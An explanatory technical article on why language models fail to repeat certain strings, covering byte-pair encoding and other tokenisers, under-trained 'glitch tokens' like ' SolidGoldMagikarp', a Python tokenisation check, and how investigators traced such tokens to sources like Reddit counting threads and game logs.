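# Why language models fail on particular strings: tokenisation and under-trained tokens

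## The failure and the concepts needed to understand it

Language models such as ChatGPT can repeat almost any short text, including nonsense words and rare names. A few strings are exceptions. Early in 2023, people who asked ChatGPT to repeat " SolidGoldMagikarp", a Reddit username with a space in front of it, got back "distribute". Rumbelow and Watkins (2023), in *SolidGoldMagikarp (plus, prompt generation)*, reported that this happened reliably over many attempts. They found the same problem with " TheNitromeFan", which came back as "182", and " guiActiveUn", which came back as " reception".

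Other people saw much the same thing. Posts from 2 February 2023, archived as *What are some of your favourite language model tokens?* (2023), report that ChatGPT and text-davinci-003, a related OpenAI model, gave "distribute", while the older text-davinci-002 gave "disperse". In a test for *Forbidden Phrases*, a Futurism news article, ChatGPT also gave "disperse". A random slip is unlikely to explain why three related models gave two near-synonyms. By 14 February OpenAI seemed to have patched ChatGPT, but the older models still failed.

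Developers build the tokeniser, the program that splits text into units for the model, separately from the model and often using different text. A string that is common in the tokeniser's text can therefore get its own unit that rarely or never appears in the model's training text.

Rumbelow and Watkins offered this only as a "possible, partial explanation", but later evidence supports it. Land and Bartolo (2024), in *Fishing for Magikarp*, tested it on OLMo, an open model whose training statistics they could obtain, and found that the units with the most abnormal stored values occurred least often in the training text.

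### From text to numbers

A model computes with numbers, so a tokeniser first converts text into them. It cuts the text into tokens, each a word, part of a word or a few bytes, and replaces each token with a number called its token ID. The vocabulary is the fixed list of all the tokens a model can read and write. GPT-2 and GPT-3, the OpenAI models behind most of the early examples, share a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens. In that vocabulary, the token " SolidGoldMagikarp", which includes the leading space, has the ID 43453. Newer vocabularies are larger. OpenAI's *gpt oss* documentation gives a figure of 201,088 tokens for a family of models that anyone can download.

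Most tokenisers build their vocabularies with byte-pair encoding (BPE), which repeatedly joins the most frequent pair of neighbouring symbols into a new, longer token. Because BPE chooses pairs by frequency alone, a username that appears often enough gets its own token, just as a common English word does.

The symbols at the bottom are usually bytes rather than letters. A byte is a number from 0 to 255, and UTF-8, the standard way to store text, writes every character as one to four bytes. "e" takes one byte, "é" takes two, and most Chinese characters take three. A tokeniser that has an entry for each byte can encode any text in any script, but some of its entries are strange. A token may hold only the first two bytes of a three-byte character, and so cannot be displayed as text. UTF-8 uses only 243 of the 256 byte values, as Land and Bartolo point out, so a token for one of the other thirteen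 never occurs in properly encoded text.

### From numbers to an answer

The model uses a token's ID as a row number in a large table of vectors (lists of numbers). Row 43453 holds the input embedding of " SolidGoldMagikarp", which is the vector the model takes as input for that token. In the smallest GPT-2 model each row has 768 numbers, so the table for the whole vocabulary holds about 38.6 million. Tokens with related meanings tend to have similar vectors. Rumbelow and Watkins first noticed the odd strings while sorting the vectors into clusters by meaning, because the strings kept appearing near the centres of unrelated clusters.

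From the input embeddings of the whole prompt, the layers of the model compute an internal state *h*, which is again a vector. A second table holds an output embedding *u* for every token. Multiplying *h* with the output embedding of token *i* (number by number, then adding up the products) gives that token's score, or logit:

$$z_i = u_i \cdot h$$

Scores can have any size and either sign. A function called softmax turns them into probabilities that add up to one:

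$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

As an invented example, suppose the vocabulary had only three tokens and, after a request to repeat the username, their scores were 4 for "distribute", 2 for "disperse" and −1 for " SolidGoldMagikarp". The exponentials of these scores are about 54.6, 7.4 and 0.4, which give probabilities of 87.6%, 11.8% and 0.6%.

The program then has to pick one token. Greedy decoding always picks the most probable one, here "distribute". Users usually see this as the setting "temperature 0". The temperature is a number that divides all the scores before the softmax. A high temperature evens out the probabilities, so unlikely tokens are picked more often. As the temperature approaches zero, the probability of the top token approaches 1. Researchers like greedy decoding for tests because the same prompt should give the same answer every time, but in practice it does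 not always do so. Rumbelow and Watkins got different answers to the same prompt at temperature 0 for many of these tokens. They guessed that several scores were nearly equal, so tiny rounding errors determined which token was picked.

Some models use the same table to read tokens and to predict them, a design called tied embeddings. GPT-2 and Google's Gemma do this, but Meta's Llama 3 uses two separate tables. With separate tables, a token can have a useful entry in one and a useless entry in the other. For example, many models place a marker at the start of every text, which the model reads constantly but never has to predict.

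### Where the numbers come from

Both tables start with more or less arbitrary values. Pre-training, the first and longest stage of training, makes them useful. The model predicts the next token at every point in a huge body of text, and after each batch of predictions an algorithm adjusts the model's numbers slightly to raise the scores of the tokens that actually came next.

OpenAI says gpt-oss was trained on trillions of tokens. If these were spread evenly over the vocabulary, each entry would occur about five million times per trillion tokens. Real counts are very uneven, and those that Land and Bartolo plot for OLMo span roughly ten orders of magnitude. Training includes very few examples of an entry at the bottom of such a range, so the entry's input embedding ends up carrying almost no information about the string it stands for.

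### A token ID does not contain the spelling

A person copying the username "SolidGoldMagikarp" can see its letters, but the model receives only the number 43453, which doesn't show how the name is spelled. The same vocabulary has a separate entry for "GoldMagikarp", number 42202. The two names share twelve letters, but their IDs don't reflect this overlap, and each ID points to its own row of the embedding table.

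Models learn the spelling of ordinary tokens indirectly, from text in which the same word also appears hyphenated, misspelt, spelled out or split into different tokens. When a token hardly ever occurs, models have little or no such text to learn from.

A model can correctly copy " SolidGoldMagikarp" in two ways. It can give the highest score to token 43453, which requires usable input and output embeddings for that token, or it can write the name in smaller pieces, which requires information about its spelling. If neither works, another token gets the highest score. The model does not receive the typed letters, so it cannot check its answer against them. Land and Bartolo observed that, after a wrong answer, OpenAI's models from before GPT-4o could not distinguish the string in the prompt from the one they had produced.

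### Under-trained tokens and glitch tokens

Writers often use the terms *under-trained token* and *glitch token* interchangeably, but the first refers to a cause and the second to a symptom. An under-trained token is a vocabulary entry that occurred rarely or never in the model's training text. A glitch token is one on which a model fails a stated test of behaviour, such as a request to repeat it.

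Raemon and CronoDAS (2023), in *Glitch Tokens*, define glitch tokens only by their symptom, as tokens "that cause anomalous output". Land and Bartolo's abstract defines them by the cause, as tokens that are nearly or entirely absent from training. In the body of the paper, they use "under-trained" instead, and keep "untrained" for cases with a clear indication that the token never occurred in training. That caution is sensible because most developers do not publish their training text, so outsiders have to infer a token's rarity from the model's weights.

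Whether a token is under-trained also depends on the model, because several models can share one vocabulary. GPT-2, GPT-J and Phi-2 all use the GPT-2 tokeniser, but Land and Bartolo confirmed " SolidGoldMagikarp" as under-trained in GPT-J and Phi-2 and not in GPT-2. They think this is probably because the two later models' training data differed more from the text used to build the tokeniser.

A token can fail a repetition test without being under-trained. In AI21's model Jamba, the weights for the start-of-text marker clearly show that it occurred in training, yet the highest output probability Land and Bartolo could get for it was about one in a hundred million, so it would fail any repetition test. They also note that some tokens pass their test but still cause wrong behaviour in other prompts, so a count of glitch tokens means little unless the test is named.

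The choice of definition greatly changes the totals. *GlitchPatch* (Tang, Qi and colleagues, 2026) tested every vocabulary entry of a Llama model by asking the model to repeat the token, spell it and count its characters. That model is a close relative of the one Land and Bartolo examined, and both have vocabularies of 128,256 entries.

| Study | Model | What it counts | Tokens | Share of vocabulary |
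|---|---|---|---|---|
| Land and Bartolo | Llama 3 8B | Suspicious weights, and an output probability below 1% when prompted to repeat | 556 | 0.4% |
| Tang and colleagues | Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | Fails repetition | 11,733 | 9.1% |
| Tang and colleagues | Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | Fails repetition, spelling or counting | 22,026 | 17.2% |

The largest figure is about forty times the smallest. Much of the gap probably comes from differences in how strict the tests were. Land and Bartolo tested only the 2,540 most suspicious entries, used repetitive prompts that make copying easy, and confirmed a token only if the model still gave it almost no probability. Tang and colleagues counted a single wrong byte in a repetition as a failure.

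Counting characters is a more doubtful criterion, because a model might miscount the letters of a word that appeared millions of times in its training data. About a quarter of the 22,026 tokens fail only that task. Tang and colleagues reply that at least 80% of each vocabulary they examined passes it, so the failures seem to depend on the token and not only on a general weakness at counting. That is a fair point, but it doesn't show that the failing tokens were rare in training. The larger Llama 3.1 70B has the same vocabulary but fails on only 15,878 tokens, which suggests that part of the total reflects a model's ability rather than the token's frequency. The smallest number in the table is the better guide to how many entries are severely under-trained. The larger numbers are better guides to how often a user might get a wrong answer from a token on its own.

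### What is at stake

The same fault can corrupt names, product codes, database fields and identifiers in program code. Willison, in *Examples of weird GPT-4 behavior for the string " davidjl"*, describes GPT-4 turning that username into "jndl", "jspb" or "JDL", any of which could pass for a real name in a table. When Tang and colleagues had five models copy sentences that contained a failing token, only 39.5% of the copies were exact. They chose those sentences for the purpose, and such tokens are much rarer in ordinary text. About 1.9% of the items in four standard benchmarks contained one, though the share was 7.6% in HumanEval, a set of programming problems. Each useless entry also takes a place in the vocabulary that a more frequent string could have had. Land and Bartolo point out that giving those places to more frequent strings would make texts shorter in tokens, so processing them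 would take less computation.

### The order of work

Diagnosing a single failing string starts with how the tokeniser splits it, because the explanation above applies only if the string, or part of it, becomes an odd token. The next steps are to trace where that token came from and work out why the model would represent it poorly. A repetition test establishes whether the failure is real and repeatable. A strange answer can still have other causes, from a filter to an ordinary spelling weakness, and these need to be ruled out before blaming the vocabulary. It then makes sense to scan all the other entries for the same fault. Whoever builds the next tokeniser and training run can avoid the problem altogether, while the operator of an existing model has to choose between repairing it and blocking the input. The final question is how well the published evidence supports each of these steps.

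## Checking how a tokeniser splits a string

A username that looks like one word can reach the model as one token or several. The tokeniser splits it by fixed rules that don't depend on the model's weights, so anyone with a copy of the tokeniser can reproduce the split.

### Learning the merge rules

Byte-pair encoding began as a way to save disk space. Gage (1994), in *A New Algorithm for Data Compression*, described a program that finds the most frequent pair of neighbouring bytes in a file, replaces it everywhere with a byte the file does not use, and repeats. His example is the string ABABCABCD. Replacing AB with X gives XXCXCD, and replacing XC with Y gives XYYD, so Y stands for ABC. Because a replacement can contain earlier ones, the method builds long units quickly. Gage notes that a run of 1,024 identical bytes shrinks to a single byte after ten replacements.

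Sennrich, Haddow and Birch (2015), in *Neural Machine Translation of Rare Words with Subword Units*, adapted the idea to translation software, which needed a fixed list of units that could still spell words it had never seen. Their version joins characters instead of bytes and keeps each joined string as a vocabulary entry. It has two parts, one that learns merge rules from a body of text and one that applies them to new text. The learning part works like this:

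1. Split every word into single characters and note how often the word occurs.
2. Count all pairs of neighbouring symbols.
3. Join the most frequent pair wherever it occurs, add the result to the vocabulary, and record the pair as the next merge rule.
4. Return to step 2 until the vocabulary is large enough.

The number of merges is the only setting. The final vocabulary contains the starting symbols plus one new token per merge.

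Suppose the whole text consists of " old" 5 times, " gold" 6 times and " goldfan", a username, 9 times. With the space written as "_", the eight starting symbols are _, o, l, d, g, f, a and n. If two pairs tie, we merge the one that appears first when reading the words in the order given. At the start, "ol" and "ld" both occur 20 times, so "ol" is merged first. The table shows seven merges. Its last two columns show how often each new token occurs once learning has finished, first in the full text and then in the text without the username.

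| Merge | Pair joined | Times seen | New token | Uses, full text | Uses, username removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | o + l | 20 | ol | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | ol + d | 20 | old | 5 | 5 |
| 3 | _ + g | 15 | _g | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | _g + old | 15 | _gold | 6 | 6 |
| 5 | _gold + f | 9 | _goldf | 0 | 0 |
| 6 | _goldf + a | 9 | _goldfa | 0 | 0 |
| 7 | _goldfa + n | 9 | _goldfan | 9 | 0 |

After the seventh merge, " gold" and " goldfan" are single tokens. " old" is still two tokens, "_" and "old", which an eighth merge would join.

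### Applying the rules

To encode new text, the tokeniser splits it into starting symbols and applies the merge rules in the order it learned them. For " gold" this gives _ g o l d, then _ g ol d, then _ g old, then _g old, and finally _gold.

The tokeniser applies its merge rules in list order rather than looking for the longest entry that fits, which makes splits hard to guess by eye. GPT-2 splits the misspelling " practitionerr" into " practition" and "err", even though its vocabulary has an entry for " practitioner". The rule that forms "err" comes much earlier in the list than the one that joins " practition" and "er", and once it has applied, no separate "er" is left to join.

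A tokeniser can also split ordinary words in odd places. Bostrom and Durrett (2020), in *Byte Pair Encoding is Suboptimal for Language Model Pretraining*, show a BPE tokeniser splitting " Completely" into " Comple", "t" and "ely". An odd split is not suspicious on its own, since a model can handle odd pieces well if it has seen them often enough.

### Two ways for a token to go unused

If the developers build the tokeniser on the full text but drop the pages with the username before they train the model, only " old" and " gold" remain. The tokeniser encodes them with "_", "old" and "_gold", so five of the seven learned tokens never occur in the training text: "ol", "_g", "_goldf", "_goldfa" and "_goldfan".

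Removing the pages accounts for only one of the five. The token _goldfan had nine uses and lost them all. The other four had no uses even in the full text, because later merges had absorbed every occurrence. These are intermediate fragments, tokens that BPE makes on the way to a longer token and seldom produces once the longer one exists. How often a token *t* survives is a matter of subtraction:

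$$\text{uses}(t) = \text{count when made}(t) - \sum_{m} \text{count}(m)$$

The sum runs over the later merges *m* that join *t* to another token. For "old" the result is 20 − 15 = 5, the five occurrences of " old". For "ol" it is 20 − 20 = 0. Both tokens are steps in building "_gold", but only "ol" is useless. An entry is suspect if it hardly ever appears outside longer tokens, not just because it is part of one.

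Sennrich and colleagues noted this in a footnote, giving the example of "safeguar", whose every occurrence in their training text had merged into "safeguard". No such fragment appeared in their test text, but they suggested undoing particular merges if one did. They also left infrequent units out of the translation model's vocabulary. The BPE vocabularies of later language models generally keep such fragments, which often end up under-trained.

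Such a fragment can still appear in input. Someone who types " goldfa", perhaps because a database field cut the name short, will produce the token _goldfa. Typos and broken lines also produce such fragments. In an open re-creation of GPT-2's training text, " practition" occurs as a token only 13 times, mostly in misspellings and in words split by a line break or stray space.

The toy text exaggerates how many tokens go unused. Seven of the eight starting symbols are also unused, since every "o" and "d" is now part of a longer token. In real text, most single letters appear on their own somewhere, in initials, formulas or rare names.

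### Byte-level BPE and the order of the IDs

A tokeniser that starts from characters has to list every character it might meet. Radford, Wu and colleagues, in *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners*, the paper that introduced GPT-2, put the cost of covering all of Unicode at more than 130,000 entries before the first merge. They started from the 256 possible byte values instead. Hugging Face's *Tokenization algorithms*, a guide from a company that distributes open models, breaks down the resulting vocabulary:

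$$256 \text{ bytes} + 50{,}000 \text{ merges} + 1 \text{ special token} = 50{,}257$$

The special token marks the end of a text.

GPT-2's IDs follow the same order. The bytes have IDs 0 to 255 and the first merge has ID 256, so subtracting 255 from a learned token's ID gives its merge number. " SolidGoldMagikarp" has ID 43453, so it came from merge 43,198.

The order partly reflects frequency. BPE always merges the most frequent pair, and a pair containing a new token can't be more frequent than that token, so the counts never rise from one merge to the next. In the toy example they run 20, 20, 15, 15, 9, 9, 9. Tokens with neighbouring IDs must therefore have had similar counts when BPE made them.

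" TheNitrome" has ID 42089 and " TheNitromeFan" has ID 42090. Since the longer token was added immediately after the shorter one, nearly every " TheNitrome" in the tokeniser's training text must have been part of " TheNitromeFan". Land and Bartolo use the shorter token as their example of an intermediate fragment.

"GoldMagikarp" (42202) was added 1,251 merges before " SolidGoldMagikarp" (43453), so it must have been somewhat more frequent than the full name with a space in front. This is plausibly because the username also appeared without the space, for example after the slash in a Reddit link. Those occurrences would count towards "GoldMagikarp" but not towards the longer token.

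Comparing IDs is a quick way to spot fragments, and it requires neither the model nor its training text. But it gives only a hint, because a large gap between two IDs doesn't prove that the shorter token is common. It also fails for entries that developers add by hand, because their IDs don't depend on frequency.

### Pre-tokenisation and the leading space

Before applying any merge rules, most tokenisers cut the text into word-like chunks, a step called pre-tokenisation, and merges may not cross from one chunk into the next. Sennrich and colleagues ignored pairs that crossed word boundaries to save computing time. Radford and colleagues found that BPE run directly on bytes used vocabulary entries for many versions of common words, such as "dog.", "dog!" and "dog?". They therefore blocked merges between different kinds of character, except that a space may join the word after it.

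A search pattern does the cutting. LiBai, an open library for training large models, includes a copy of GPT-2's pattern, which recognises these chunks:

- the English endings 's, 't, 're, 've, 'm, 'll and 'd
- a run of letters, with at most one space in front
- a run of digits, with at most one space in front
- a run of other visible symbols, with at most one space in front
- any white space that is left over

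Under this pattern, " goldfan99" becomes " goldfan" and "99", and no learned token can span the two. Capital letters can also change where a string is split, because the pattern lists contraction endings only in lower case. "don't" becomes "don" and "'t", but "DON'T" becomes "DON", "'" and "T". This was an oversight, according to a comment in the code.

The exception for spaces matters most for diagnosing a failure. In the toy vocabulary, " goldfan" is one token. Without the space, as at the start of a text or right after a quotation mark, only the first two merge rules apply, because all the others involve "_", and the string splits into five tokens: g, old, f, a and n. Similarly, when "SolidGoldMagikarp" has no space before it, GPT-2's tokeniser can't use entry 43453 and uses shorter entries instead, including "GoldMagikarp".

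Two people can therefore type what looks like the same request and give the model different tokens. If one puts the username in quotation marks and the other leaves it after a space, one request may fail and the other succeed. Hugging Face's GPT-2 tokeniser can also hide the difference through its add_prefix_space setting, which adds a space before the first word so that it is treated like any other word. The setting is off by default, but when it is on, a test that seems to leave out the space includes it.

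Newer tokenisers may attach characters other than a space to the start of a word. Land and Bartolo explain that the tokeniser for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 allows a single punctuation mark or tab at the start of a token, so its vocabulary has entries such as "$PostalCodesNL". If a space comes before the dollar sign, the tokeniser puts the two in a separate chunk and can't use that entry. Land and Bartolo think this sensitivity to the preceding character probably left such tokens even more severely under-trained. A string that starts with a symbol is therefore worth testing with a few different characters in front, not only a space.

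### WordPiece and Unigram

WordPiece, the method behind Google's BERT models, also builds longer tokens by joining pairs. It differs from BPE in how it chooses the pair. Hugging Face gives this score:

$$\text{score}(a,b) = \frac{\text{freq}(ab)}{\text{freq}(a)\times\text{freq}(b)}$$

A pair scores highly if its two parts rarely occur apart. In the toy text, "f" and "a" occur nine times each and always together, so "fa" scores 9/81, or about 0.11. "ol" is more than twice as frequent but scores only 20/400, or 0.05. With the same rule for ties, seven merges produce fa, fan, ol, old, _g, _old and _gold.

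The tokeniser then writes " old" and " gold" as single tokens and " goldfan" as "_gold" plus "fan". Four of the seven new tokens (fa, ol, old and _g) have no uses left in the full text, the same number as with BPE, though WordPiece left different fragments. Google's original implementation was never public, as Bostrom and Durrett point out, so its details may differ from this formula.

Unigram works in the opposite direction. It starts with far more candidate tokens than it needs and removes the least useful ones. Kudo (2018), in *Subword Regularization*, gives every token a probability and treats the probability of a split as the product over its tokens:

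$$P(x_1,\dots,x_k) = p(x_1)\times p(x_2)\times\dots\times p(x_k)$$

The tokeniser normally encodes a text by choosing the most probable split. The training program builds the vocabulary by estimating how much less probable the whole training text would become without each candidate token. It drops the candidates that make the least difference, re-estimates the probabilities and repeats. It never drops single characters, so the tokeniser can still encode any word made of them.

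Fragments get low expected counts in this process. In an invented example, "_goldfan" has probability 0.4, "_goldfa" has 0.001 and "n" has 0.01. The username then has probability 0.4 as one token and 0.00001 as "_goldfa" plus "n". Considering just these two splits, nine occurrences of the username give "_goldfa" an expected count of about 0.0002.

*Which Pieces Does Unigram Tokenization Really Need?* (Land and Pinter, 2025) describes how SentencePiece, the standard Unigram software, prunes such candidates. It first drops any token with an expected count below 0.5. Later it removes tokens that are not the best way to write their own text, and then those that matter least to the probability of the text. A fragment that survived the first cut would probably be removed in the last, because the text is almost as probable without it.

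Bostrom and Durrett compared the results on English Wikipedia, using vocabularies of 20,000 tokens. Both methods left a "dead zone" of very rare entries, largely because the text contained uncommon characters, including Chinese and Japanese ones. BPE's dead zone was about 1,500 entries larger (7.5% of the vocabulary), and they attribute the difference to intermediate fragments.

However, Unigram does not prevent unused tokens when the model's training text lacks strings that were common in the tokeniser's. If a username is frequent in the tokeniser's text, its token survives pruning because it is useful there. If the developers then train the model on text without the username, the token will be as unused as it would be under BPE.

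Land and Bartolo surveyed only models with BPE tokenisers, so it is unclear from their results how much better Unigram models do in practice. Most developers still choose BPE, but its shorter token sequences are a weak reason to prefer it. Land and Pinter found that, with vocabularies of 32,768 tokens, BPE needed only 0.3% fewer tokens than Unigram for the text used to build the tokenisers. Some newer versions of BPE also remove fragments.

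### Unreachable tokens and partial characters

An intermediate fragment is rare, but text can still produce it. Land and Bartolo call a token *unreachable* if the tokeniser never produces it from any text. They test a token by decoding it into a string and encoding that string again. If the same ID doesn't come back, they count the token as unreachable. The toy fragment "_goldfa" passes, because encoding " goldfa" gives "_goldfa" again. The test therefore doesn't measure how often a token occurs.

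Unreachable tokens usually come from configuration errors or from conflicts between learned entries and manually added ones. Cohere's Command R models had more than 1,400 manually added emoji tokens that no text could produce, and it was clear from the model weights that they were untrained. Stability AI took over most of GPT-4's tokeniser for StableLM2 but made it split numbers into single digits, which made the existing entries for longer numbers unreachable. Some vocabularies, including those of Llama 2 and Mistral, have one entry for an ordinary character and another for the byte that encodes it. The tokeniser uses the first, so the second is redundant.

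An unreachable token can still have occurred in training. Land and Bartolo found over 200 unreachable combinations of spaces and line breaks in OLMo's tokeniser, but the training statistics showed that the model had seen many of them. They traced part of the discrepancy to a change in the software library that runs the tokeniser, so the same vocabulary file can produce different splits under different versions of the library.

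Tokens that contain only part of a UTF-8 character need separate treatment. UTF-8 encodes the euro sign as three bytes, E2, 82 and AC in hexadecimal. Byte-level BPE may first join E2 with 82 and later add AC, which leaves a token for the first two bytes alone. The tokeniser may still use that token for the subscript "₂", which starts with the same two bytes. If no other character that starts with them is common in the training text, the token is an intermediate fragment like any other. Land and Bartolo think this mechanism explains many of the under-trained partial-character tokens they found.

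The decoding test does not work on tokens that contain only part of a character. For example, two of the three bytes in a euro sign are not valid text, so the decoder typically replaces them with the symbol "�". Encoding that symbol gives its own three bytes, or a token for them, but never the original ID. The token therefore looks unreachable even if the tokeniser uses it often. Land and Bartolo exclude partial characters from the unreachable category for this reason and list them separately.

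### Running the check

The check itself takes a few lines of code. This version uses Hugging Face's transformers library and GPT-2's tokeniser:

```python
from transformers import AutoTokenizer

tok = AutoTokenizer.from_pretrained("gpt2")
name = "SolidGoldMagikarp"

for text in [name, " " + name]:
    ids = tok.encode(text, add_special_tokens=False)
    print(repr(text), ids)
    for i in ids:
        piece = tok.decode([i], clean_up_tokenization_spaces=False)
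        again = tok.encode(piece, add_special_tokens=False)
        print(i, repr(piece), again == [i])
```

The check encodes the string with and without a leading space, prints the IDs, decodes each ID separately and re-encodes the decoded text. The username "SolidGoldMagikarp" becomes the single ID 43453 with the space and several IDs without it, including 42202 for "GoldMagikarp".

| Result | What it suggests |
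|---|---|
| A rare string has a single ID | The string has its own entry, which may be under-trained |
| One of several pieces is long or strange | That piece is the suspect; compare its ID with those of longer tokens that contain it |
| All pieces are short and common | An under-trained token is an unlikely cause |
| A piece decodes to "�" | Probably a partial character; inspect its bytes instead |
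| A readable piece returns a different ID | The decoder may have altered the text, or the token may depend on what surrounds it |

The last row doesn't mention unreachable tokens because an ID the encoder has just produced is reachable, at least in that context. Someone who finds an odd entry in a vocabulary file can test whether it is reachable by decoding its ID, encoding the resulting string and checking whether the result is the same ID.

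Some tokenisers drop the leading space when they decode a single token, so " gold" comes back as "gold" and the comparison fails although nothing is wrong with the token. Looking up the entry in the vocabulary file shows whether the token includes the space, which usually appears there as a visible symbol.

It also helps to decode the whole list of IDs at once and compare the result with the original string, because a tokeniser can lose part of the input before the model receives it. StarCoder2, a model for code, has no entry for the byte F1, and Land and Bartolo found that its tokeniser replaces that byte with the end-of-text marker.

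The check should use the same tokeniser software as the model. Hugging Face offers a "slow" and a "fast" version of many tokenisers, and the two don't always give the same result. Land and Bartolo report that 01.AI, which develops the Yi models, advises against the fast version, and that an error in StableLM2 was fixed by disabling the slow one.

For closed models, the check depends on what the developer has published. OpenAI publishes its tokenisers in a library called tiktoken. When Land and Bartolo looked at Anthropic's models in 2024, they found only a tokeniser for Claude 2, with a note that it was not accurate for Claude 3. Without the right tokeniser, a tester can only vary the spacing and punctuation around the string and see whether the answers change. Any change could come from a difference in tokenisation, but it could also have other causes.

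## Tracing where an odd token came from

After finding that a string has its own token, investigators look for the text in which it appeared often enough to get one. OpenAI has not published the text it used to build GPT-2's tokeniser, so they have to work backwards from the string. Rumbelow and Watkins called this "glitch token archaeology" and worked through a list of about 140 odd tokens.

It helps to check first who built the tokeniser. Land and Bartolo explain that Llama 3 and Qwen1.5 both have the token " ForCanBeConverted" because Meta and Alibaba extended OpenAI's GPT-4 vocabulary. The token reflects OpenAI's text, so searching Meta's or Alibaba's text for its source would waste time.

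### Where to look

The easiest method is to search the web for the exact string in quotation marks. This works well for distinctive names but badly for fragments. Rumbelow and Watkins searched for images of "ーン", two Japanese characters, and found Mejiro McQueen, a character from an anime series about racehorses. The name ends in "ーン", but so do many English words when spelled in Japanese, such as "blockchain".

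When an odd token is a fragment, a longer token that contains it is a better search term. The GPT-2 token "oreAnd" appears in unrelated program code, such as functions named "IgnoreAndReturn". The vocabulary also contains "oreAndOnline", "InstoreAndOnline" and "BuyableInstoreAndOnline", and the last of these points directly to online shops.

The ID can help too, since neighbouring IDs imply similar counts. "natureconservancy" has ID 41380 and "assetsadobe" has 41383. If both strings occur on every page of one website, their counts should be almost equal. Both do seem to come from the website of the Nature Conservancy, an environmental charity. Close IDs alone are weak evidence of a shared source, since thousands of unrelated strings also have similar counts.

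The most reliable way to trace an odd token is to search a large body of text, such as OpenWebText, the open re-creation of GPT-2's training text. *Glitch Token Catalog*, a post on the forum LessWrong, lists how many OpenWebText files, out of 20,610, contain each odd token and describes the text around it.

| GPT-2 token | Files | Where it occurs |
|---|---|---|
| catentry | 4 | Inventory data |
| UCHIJ | 5 | "UCHIJAAAA", in crash logs from the game Minecraft |
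| EngineDebug | 3 | "UnityEngineDebugBin", for example in an error log from the game RimWorld |
| ÛÛ | 3 | Descriptions of pirated games on download sites |
| @#& | 25 | Censored swear words, and a script for a Minecraft add-on |
| ?????- | 3 | Tweets that a web page failed to display |
| ?????-?????- | 0 | Unknown |

These searches corrected some earlier guesses. Rumbelow and Watkins had thought that "EngineDebug" most likely came from a cheat code for the game Extreme Paintbrawl 4. A string can also be spread unevenly across files. One file contains "@#&" 3,299 times, and the other 24 contain it between one and four times each.

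OpenWebText is an imitation of the text that OpenAI used to train the model, which may differ from the text used to build the tokeniser. A match shows what kind of document contains the string. A count of zero is consistent with the model never having seen the token, but doesn't explain where the token came from.

### The r/counting usernames

r/counting is a section of Reddit where people take turns posting the next number. It has run for years, and its members keep a ranking of who has posted most. Six odd tokens in GPT-2's vocabulary match names from this small community: " SolidGoldMagikarp", " TheNitromeFan", " davidjl", " Smartstocks", " Adinida" and " RandomRedditorWithNo".

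Reddit shows the author's name above every post, so when someone posts thousands of numbers, their name appears thousands of times too. Willison notes that the top-ranked user, davidjl123, had made 163,477 posts. The token is "davidjl", without the "123", because pre-tokenisation splits off the digits.

The direct evidence is that the tokens are in the published vocabulary, five of them match complete usernames, and all six users posted heavily in r/counting. The rest of the explanation is inferred, because nobody outside OpenAI has shown that the tokeniser's training text included counting threads, or that OpenAI collected those threads with the usernames included.

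As a rough check, if the threads are the source, the people who posted most should have the lowest token IDs. The top poster's token, " davidjl", does have the lowest ID of the three, at 23282, compared with 42090 for " TheNitromeFan" and 43453 for " SolidGoldMagikarp". However, three names are a small sample, and the figure of 163,477 dates from 2023, four years after OpenAI released GPT-2.

The threads seem a more likely source of the names than the ranking, which Rumbelow and Watkins thought was the source. A ranking lists each name only once or a few times, so the tokeniser's training text would have to include a great many copies of the ranking for the names to become tokens.

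The same people were also active elsewhere. Lost Media Wiki's *Twitch Plays Pokémon (partially found footage of Let's Play channel; 2014)* credits davidjl123 with helping to compile a timeline of a popular game stream, and SolidGoldMagikarp reportedly took part in that community too. Those posts would have added to the counts, but six names from one ranking are hard to explain without r/counting.

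Other usernames are harder to explain. " petertodd" and " gmaxwell" almost certainly refer to two Bitcoin developers, Peter Todd and Greg Maxwell. Maxwell has suggested that bots flooded Reddit with abuse about them, and that someone later removed it for being repetitive, which left the tokens without text to train on. A critic replied that a language model could still write short biographies of both men, which would be surprising if a filter had removed most mentions of them. The biographies don't refute Maxwell's explanation, which requires only that the spam was removed, but no public evidence confirms it.

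### Shops, games and garbled text

Rumbelow and Watkins traced "BuyableInstoreAndOnline" to the underlying code of a web page that sold a dress. The same code contained other odd tokens, including "quickShipAvailable", "inventoryQuantity" and "catentry". Finding a group of rare strings on one page is strong evidence that they share an origin, whereas a single match could be a coincidence. Shoppers never see this code, but a program that collects web pages without separating the visible text from the rest will pick it up for every product.

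Games account for another large group. Crash logs and saved games repeat the same internal names many times, and players post these files online when they ask for help. Fan sites are another source. Rumbelow and Watkins traced a cluster of tokens, including " Leilan" and " Mechdragon", to the Japanese mobile game Puzzle & Dragons. One of the oddest, "サーティワン", means "thirty-one". A reader connected it to a promotion in the game for Baskin-Robbins, the ice cream chain with 31 flavours. The promotion put the word in front of seven names.

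The token " TPPStreamerBot" points to the stream where davidjl123 and SolidGoldMagikarp were active. Bulbapedia's *Twitch Plays Pokémon* describes a channel, launched in February 2014, where viewers control a Pokémon game by typing commands into the chat. Fans call it TPP, and it has its own section on Reddit. The token looks like the name of an automated account that posted there, though the main evidence for this is the abbreviation.

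Long runs of "ÃÂ" appear when a program repeatedly misreads each byte of UTF-8 text as a separate character. The first misreading turns a non-breaking space, which takes two bytes, into "Â" followed by a space. If the program saves the result and misreads it again, the page shows "ÃÂ", then "ÃÂÃÂ", and the run doubles with every further round. BPE builds tokens for these runs by joining each one to a copy of itself, so GPT-2's vocabulary has a series of these tokens, each twice as long as the last. The longest occurs 9,468 times in OpenWebText. *Glitch Token Catalog* traced all the long runs to old comments on a single website.

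Sometimes an odd token comes from the developer's own text processing. The Yi models have tokens such as "nConsequently" and "nInterestingly". Programmers write a line break as "\n", and Land and Bartolo suspect that a processing error left the "n" attached to the next word. They also found tokens in Cohere's Command R models that combine the English flag with invisible characters, and traced them to an open-source program that converts Wikipedia pages and replaces pictures of flags with emoji. A web search for such a string may find nothing, because it exists only after the conversion.

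### StarCoder2, where the source is public

BigCode, the open research project that built StarCoder2, published the text behind the model's tokeniser, so Land and Bartolo could look up under-trained tokens in the very text that produced them. In several cases they found a single document:

- A file that shows how long variable names can be in Java, a programming language, repeats a string that begins "Loremipumdolorsitamet", a misspelt version of the usual Latin filler text. It produced several very long tokens.
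- A document full of base-64 strings, which represent binary data as letters and digits, produced tokens such as "BjKPZFq".
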